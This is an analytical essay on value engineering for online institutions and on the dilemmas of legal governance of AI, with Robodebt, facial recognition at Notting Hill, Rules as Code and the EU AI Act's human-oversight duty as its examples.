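**Relaxing a threshold can raise a rule's score.** Noriega and colleagues write that when an overall assessment is unsatisfactory, stakeholders can usually reach a compromise by changing how they combine the scores, simplifying the measurements or relaxing the thresholds. If the passengers in the illustration accept 5% late sales instead of 10%, rule A's late-sales score rises from −0.4 to 0.1 and its equal-weight average from 0.2 to 0.45. Rule A then meets every threshold, although passengers still can't buy tickets any later than before.

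The group would reply that the thresholds belong to the stakeholders, who may lower them as part of a bargain. That is fair if the passengers agreed freely and got something in return. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell whether they did or simply gave in, so the original thresholds should stay on the record.

**Stakeholders may never agree.** The 2023 paper assumes that they can reach consensus on the values and goals, how to score and combine them, the effects of the rules and the criteria for alignment. This is a strong assumption for a railway and its passengers, who would have opposite reasons for choosing the weights. Noriega and colleagues soften it by letting each stakeholder keep private scoring functions alongside the agreed ones. This keeps disagreement visible, but somebody still has to combine the private results. Noriega and Plaza say openly that the project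 may end if stakeholders can't agree on which values to include and how to order them.

Noriega and colleagues say that the owner has the last word because the owner commissions the system and keeps it running. This is hard to reconcile with a complaint in their 2021 article about the online game *League of Legends*. The company first had a jury of players judge abusive behaviour, then introduced automated penalties, and then rewarded players whose teammates praised them. Noriega and colleagues note that the company decided throughout what broke the "honour rules", so not every stakeholder had a say in assessing "fun".

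Casanovas and Noriega defend the owner's role by arguing that the system's success depends on its users. Players can switch to another game, so the threat of leaving gives them leverage. Passengers on the only railway line in a region have much less leverage, and people who depend on an online benefits office have almost none.

Osman and Sierra (2018), in *Responsible Technologies*, give users more power. They work at the same Barcelona institute and had tested uHelp, an app for finding volunteers for everyday tasks, with a community of single parents in the city. In their proposed extension, a mother asks that user profiles include ID numbers because a school requires them. Members argue about security and privacy, and the app shows that accepting the proposal would leave 45% of them dissatisfied. They settle on an optional field, and the software updates itself. The debate and the automatic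 update were only planned.

Indirect stakeholders have little say in the design. The group defines them as those whom the system affects but who neither use it directly nor take part in its decisions. Easyrider's include banks, transport authorities and the residents of the cities it serves. The group requires designers to account explicitly for the values of direct stakeholders, but not for those of indirect ones. Transport authorities can fall back on the law, since every online institution has to be compatible with it. Residents kept awake by extra night trains depend on the owner and engineer to take mindfulness seriously. Noriega and Plaza later count residents among the users of a city's traffic system, which would bring them into the design, though whoever runs the process still decides who counts as a user.

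Noriega and colleagues admit in a footnote to the 2023 paper that three of their heuristics together amount to a weak form of consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an action is right. It is weak because they treat values as goals only within one institution, and only if its stakeholders agree.

Someone who believes that a disabled passenger has a right to assistance will reject any score in which fuller trains can make up for missing help. Designers using the method can accommodate this belief by making assistance a strict rule. Noriega and Plaza allow for "critical states", conditions that must always hold or must never occur. A right expressed this way is not averaged with other values, but the scores then can't be used to choose between two strict conditions that conflict.

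### Measured values and liability

Casanovas joins this line of work with *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, which he wrote with Noriega. They divide AI risk into three kinds. Inertial risk follows long-term trends in technology and markets, disruptive risk comes from unexpected events and innovations, and fundamental risk comes from the autonomy of AI systems. They recommend value engineering only for fundamental risk.

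Noriega and Casanovas treat avoiding a harm as a value. They argue that if designers can align a system with avoiding a specific harm, they can measure how far it avoids that harm, and therefore measure the harm itself. They conclude that if value-aligned systems are possible, so are "risk-bound" systems, for which people can objectively assess liability and arrange compensation. A footnote limits the claim to what the engineering method used can support.

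Liability involves deciding who pays for harm as well as measuring it. Casanovas and Noriega give the example of a pathologist who lets an AI system screen tissue samples under a protocol that the hospital has approved. A count of missed tumours wouldn't show how to divide the cost among the pathologist, the hospital and the supplier. In their account, professional duties, contracts and insurance mostly determine that. The count would still help, since all three parties could argue from the same figures.

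### What anyone has tested

Nobody appears to have tested conscientious design on a working online institution. Noriega and colleagues call Easyrider a "toy example" and their heuristics "work in progress". The thresholds are invented, and no railway, agency or passenger negotiated them. Noriega and Plaza also make their case with a worked example in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*.

Noriega and Plaza propose policy sandboxes, simulations in which designers test rules on artificial agents with different values. A railway could use one to compare rules A and B before imposing either on real passengers. The designers would choose the simulated passengers' values, though, so a sandbox could expose a badly designed rule but couldn't confirm that the designers had understood anyone's values.

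A field test is most likely to come from VALAWAI, a European project on "value-aware" AI that helped to fund both the 2023 paper and Noriega and Casanovas's paper on risk. Its progress report for October 2023 to March 2025, CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, covers social media, social robots and medical decisions. The researchers had begun collecting data and holding focus groups, and were still setting up experiments on the harms of existing AI. They had developed measures of how well norms align with values, and had described six conversations with a robot that could see. They had also found that the moral values people express online help to distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely. Those results are relevant to detecting values, but they don't show that an institution's rules can promote them.

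The project's outputs on CORDIS include tools for managing medical protocols, a paper on value alignment in participatory budgeting, and a software library for calculating value alignment, which Spain's national research council registered in December 2024. The list contains no trial of an online institution built by conscientious design. Neither the 2023 paper nor the risk paper, which the Spanish project VAE also helped to fund, describes such a trial.

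In July 2026 VALAWAI, which the European Innovation Council (EIC) funds with about €3.9 million, was approaching its final phase. The EIC's project page, *VALAWAI*, still listed validation in real-world settings among the next steps.

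## The dilemmas of legal governance

A railway and its passengers can, at least in principle, agree on a number to represent "flexibility". Laws contain many words like "reasonable" and "fair" that nobody has turned into numbers, and they bind people who never agreed to them. Casanovas and Noriega use the term "legal governance" for both regulating AI and regulating by means of AI, using law together with standards, ethics and technical design. They say they present its difficulties as dilemmas to keep the exposition simple, and most of the choices are in fact matters of degree.

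The abstract of the 2022 article by Casanovas and Noriega lists three dilemmas: normative autonomy, legal isomorphism and modes of regulation. In place of modes of regulation, the 2023 article lists regulative reflexivity, the question of whether a regulatory system should consist only of rules. These are probably two names for the same dilemma, but the evidence is mainly that the other two names match.

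The conflict between rights and control also changes position. It comes near the end of the 2023 Mexican article, as "a fourth dilemma", while in the 2022 abstract it is the starting point for the other three. Casanovas and Noriega wrote the Mexican article first, so they seem to have moved a late addition to the start of the argument.

### Human control or control by AI

The dilemma of normative autonomy concerns who should control intelligent systems. People have to intervene to make AI useful and keep its risks small. But these systems learn and act with growing independence, so perhaps they should control themselves or be controlled by other AI systems.

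The argument for governance by people is that they can answer to a court and can notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal. Machines, however, work faster and can handle more volume. Casanovas and Noriega think that smart factories and hybrid online systems already need automatic compliance checks in real time, which human staff could not provide. The conflict predates AI agents. Brownsword (2024) observes in *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* that much of people's discontent with law comes from its human nature, yet they remain attached to that nature.

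Casanovas, in *The Redefinition of Power*, recounts a case that both sides could use. In 2017 London's police tested facial recognition on a million visitors to the Notting Hill carnival, and the software found 35 matches with their wanted lists. Human examiners rejected 30. The police arrested the other five, but only one was the right person, and that person was no longer wanted but still on an outdated list. The examiners caught 30 of the 34 false matches, which is a strong argument for having them. But they missed the four that led to wrong arrests, and they could not have discovered that the list was outdated by comparing faces. A second program that checked the list against current records might have caught that error.

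### Rules alone or room for contradiction

Computer models of law usually consist of "if… then…" rules and classical logic. They are attractive because anyone can trace how the program reached a result, and two people with the same facts get the same answer.

Casanovas and Noriega take their objection from the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who gave "All rules have exceptions" as one form of the paradox of self-reference. If that sentence is a rule, it must have an exception, which would be a rule without exceptions, so the sentence is false. Bertrand Russell dealt with such paradoxes by sorting statements into levels, with a statement about rules on a higher level than the rules it describes. This suggests that a regulator may have to look outside the rules to decide when to make an exception to them.

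Contradictions cause more practical trouble. Suppose a benefits office has two rules: an approved claim becomes payable after five days, and no claim is payable until an identity check is complete. If the check takes eight days, the claim is both payable and not payable on day six. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program applying both rules could also validly conclude that the claimant owes the office money.

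Most researchers in AI and law have settled on "rules plus exceptions", using defeasible logics, in which one rule can defeat the conclusion of another. The office could rank the identity rule above the payment rule to remove the contradiction. This works for conflicts that somebody foresaw. Casanovas and Noriega ask whether systems should go further and accept contradictions, let outside factors change the result, or allow for uncertainty. This would make them less predictable. If a program can return "undetermined", someone has to decide the case, and an official with that power may use it to help a claimant or to act on a prejudice.

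### What happens to "reasonable notice"

Legal isomorphism is the practice of making a computer model of law follow the structure of the legal text. An early landmark was a logic program of the British Nationality Act, written by a group at Imperial College London in the 1980s. Such a model is easy to maintain, because when parliament amends a section the programmer knows which rule to change, and a lawyer can check the model against the text side by side.

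Casanovas and Noriega object that legal texts allow much ambiguity. People interpret terms like "contract" and "justice" in contradictory ways, both now and over time, and the two hold that logical representation can't eliminate the human conflict behind those interpretations.

A lease might let the landlord enter the flat after giving "reasonable notice". A programmer might write this as a rule that entry is lawful if and only if the landlord sent notice at least 24 hours before.

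| Situation | Result of the rule | What a judge might well decide |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord gives 24 hours' notice, knowing the tenant is in hospital and can't read messages | Lawful | Unreasonable |
| A pipe bursts and the landlord gives ten minutes' notice | Unlawful | Reasonable |
| The landlord gives 20 hours' notice and the tenant replies "fine" | Unlawful | Reasonable |

The programmer can add exceptions for emergencies, absence and consent, but must then define each of those terms. The list will also cover only situations that someone has thought of. The tenant also loses the chance to argue that 24 hours is too short in general, or that what was reasonable ten years ago no longer is.

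This loss comes from replacing "reasonable notice" with a number, though, rather than from mirroring the lease. A strict copy would keep the phrase as a condition, and a person would decide whether it holds. The third dilemma is therefore less stark than it first looks, since a model can follow the structure of a text without fixing the meaning of every term in it.

The alternative is to acquire legal knowledge elsewhere, for example by training a program on thousands of decided tenancy cases. It might pick up patterns in what judges find reasonable that no statute contains. In their 2022 chapter for Velarde Hermida and Martín Serrano, Noriega and Casanovas draw on work by Vanderstichele to argue that the program's predictions are neither precedents nor facts, although they have normative value. A tenant who loses a case because of such a prediction is still entitled to ask what rule they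 broke.

### Rules as Code

Rules as Code is the publication of official law as executable rules. According to Casanovas and Noriega, agencies in New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and France have been developing it since 2018, explicitly to reduce the role of law firms as intermediaries. Casanovas and Noriega complain that the approach imposes "authorised" interpretations on citizens. They also find it disturbing that the consultancy Gartner said machine-readable legislation achieves, among other things, the removal of room for interpretation, because the law enacted is then the law applied.

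The lease example illustrates their worry. If a housing agency publishes the 24-hour rule as the law, it decides what is reasonable before any tenant has brought a case, partly so that tenants won't need a lawyer who might disagree.

Coding legal rules can be defended on the ground that agencies already apply internal interpretations that citizens never see, whereas published code lets people test them. Where a statute contains a number, such as a pension age, coding it loses very little. The criticism is strongest where an agency replaces an open term, such as "reasonable", and then treats its own version as final. Most of the criticism does not apply to code that leaves such terms to a person and that a court can overrule. Casanovas and Noriega thought it too early for a verdict. They accept that agencies will need automation to get through millions of cases a year, provided they keep staff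 and time for hard cases and a way to correct errors.

By 2025 Casanovas had also traced the habit to platforms, which first used simple rules to set what their users could do. Public agencies then began programming their dealings with citizens in a similar way. In both cases, he argues, the program ends up configuring the user.

### Easier rights and tighter control

The wider conflict is that AI can help people exercise their rights, and reduce their waiting time, while increasing the state's control over them. Casanovas and Noriega use criminal-record certificates as one example. Someone who needs a certificate to start a job may lose the job while an office works through its backlog, so a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. An automated service could answer within minutes, but it would need a complete, machine-readable record of convictions, which other agencies will also find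 uses for.

Casanovas and Noriega point to "citizen twins", digital replicas of real people that governments can assemble from health files, credit histories, phone locations, criminal records and camera footage. Gartner listed them as an emerging technology for government. Their stated purposes include helping patients and older people, but a government could also use them to score its citizens' behaviour. Casanovas adds that the relationship between an administration and its citizens is unequal, because it can identify and profile them closely while they rarely learn what it knows.

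The design of a faster service partly determines how much control it requires. For example, a certificate service could show an employer only whether a relevant conviction exists, then delete the query. This would reduce the conflict but not eliminate it, because the government would still hold the underlying record.

### Robodebt

Casanovas and Noriega call Robodebt a paradigm case of hasty automation. Australia's government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023.

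Australian law sets many benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and lived on benefits from January to June. Robodebt averaged her income over 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each one, including those when she was on benefits. It then demanded repayment unless she could prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips.

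The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

Robodebt mainly illustrates the first dilemma, because the government removed most of the human checking that had come before a debt. It also illustrates the fourth, because the government used a link between tax and welfare data to pursue people when it could have helped to pay them correctly. It is a poor example of the dangers of legal isomorphism. The law required earnings for each fortnight and the program used an average, so a program that closely matched the statute would have exposed the mistake.

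### The EU's human-oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act takes the human side of the first dilemma. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. For remote facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The article does not prevent any of these people from using other AI systems to help them.

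The duty doesn't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act would probably not have stopped Robodebt even in Europe. It lists decisions to reclaim public benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing an annual income by 26 is little more than following such a rule. A law aimed at autonomous systems may not cover a very simple program that officials have left to run by itself.

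In his 2025 book, Casanovas says he still has no clear answer to the dilemmas. He proposes supervising the relationship between people and machines rather than each separately. Smart factories use two closed loops, one for physical resources and one for the terminals that supervise them. He would add a third loop for ethical and legal values, partly automated and open to human intervention. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to program law and ethics completely, but he would program as much of them as possible. The carnival case supports his proposal, since the list, the software and the examiners each contributed to the failure. But a third loop still needs someone with the authority to stop the other two, and he leaves open how and when people should intervene.

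### Choices before code

Casanovas and Noriega conclude that no general theory solves all the dilemmas. They see only partial answers, which depend on the sector, its legal requirements and what the technical setting allows. They insist that designers should state their ethical, legal and political assumptions before they build, because those assumptions determine what the system contains and how people apply it. For the housing agency, that would mean deciding in advance which terms stay open, who may override the program, which records it may consult and who hears complaints.

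This advice is sensible, but Robodebt also shows that it is insufficient. The Royal Commission found that in 2014 government lawyers had questioned the legality of averaging, and that the proposal put to Cabinet the following year mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law. The lawyers had asked the right question early enough, but explicit choices protect people only if outsiders can see them.

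Casanovas has three ideas about who those outsiders might be. The middle-out approach relies on institutions that link state rules with self-regulation. In the lease example, parliament would keep the phrase "reasonable notice", the rental platform would set 24 hours as a default, and a body of tenants and landlords would review disputes and revise the default. Noriega and Casanovas see these institutions as bridges between service platforms and citizens' rights, and hope they will ease the conflict between authority imposed from above and order that emerges from people's dealings with one another.

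The meta-rule of law extends the protection of rights from state law to contracts, standards, technical protocols and ethical codes. In Spanish and Catalan, Casanovas calls it a "state of rights", a variation on the usual term for the rule of law. Software can implement part of it. For example, a photographer can use the Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard since 2018, to attach machine-readable terms of use to a picture. But Noriega and Casanovas accept that nobody can embed human rights fully in code, so automated schemes have to coexist with institutions that validate, monitor and audit them in ordinary language. Casanovas describes a minimum level of protection in this framework, but he gives no order of precedence for cases where a platform's protocol and a professional code conflict, so a court would still have to set one.

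Linked democracy, which Casanovas developed with Marta Poblet and Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel, concerns participation by groups of people who use technology and data to pool knowledge, make decisions and act on them. Theorists of deliberative democracy value informed and respectful discussion, and theorists of epistemic democracy hold that large groups can reach sound decisions. Linked democracy adds the study of the tools and settings that make such discussion or decisions possible. Casanovas had in mind projects like Ushahidi, a platform on which volunteers map crises.

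In 2025 Casanovas wrote that in his earlier work he had been too optimistic about the internet and had underestimated the obstacles facing the Arab Spring. He also wrote that platforms like Ushahidi had not produced the civic autonomy people expected. He still defends these platforms as civic technology, but he now gives more weight to the power of states, on which such projects often depend.

### Forbidden or impossible

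Noriega and Casanovas warn against regimentation, which makes a rule impossible to break. They quote the computer scientist Carl Adam Petri's remark that things we dislike should be impossible instead of forbidden. Yet the same chapter recommends online institutions, which give effect only to actions that comply with their rules. In the desk auction, for example, the €5 raise goes unpunished but has no effect.

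Part of the answer is that some rules define an activity. A disallowed €5 raise doesn't count as a bid, just as an illegal chess move doesn't count as a move, and few people would want a right to make either. Noriega's group can also reply that norms may discourage, fine or inform, as when Easyrider lets a travel agency make a mistake and then fines it. An institution can therefore recognise a violation, record it and attach a consequence.

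*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, contrasts regimentation, such as a station barrier that keeps out anyone without a ticket, with enforcement that leaves people able to break a rule. It gives a reason to prefer enforcement for many rules, since some circumstances justify a breach, such as driving above the speed limit in an emergency. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther questions the hope that AI could bring about a world without deviant behaviour, and considers what such a world would mean for a democratic constitutional state.

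The definition of an online institution allows for appeals and exceptions, but designers have to build them in. An appeal can be a recognised action that suspends a penalty and sends the case to a person. Some hospitals let staff override the lock on a patient's file in an emergency, provided the system logs the access for later review. A benefits office could give its officials a similar power. However, software can't process a complaint for which it has no form. Because the owner makes the final decisions about the rules, people also need access to an outside court. The requirement of legal compatibility should secure that access wherever the law provides it.

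Justified disobedience is harder to accommodate. A passenger who thinks a fare rule is unlawful can board without a ticket, accept the fine and contest it, and the court may strike the rule down. If software keeps the door shut, she has no fine to contest. She can still sue over the refusal, but she has to start the case herself, and she misses the train.
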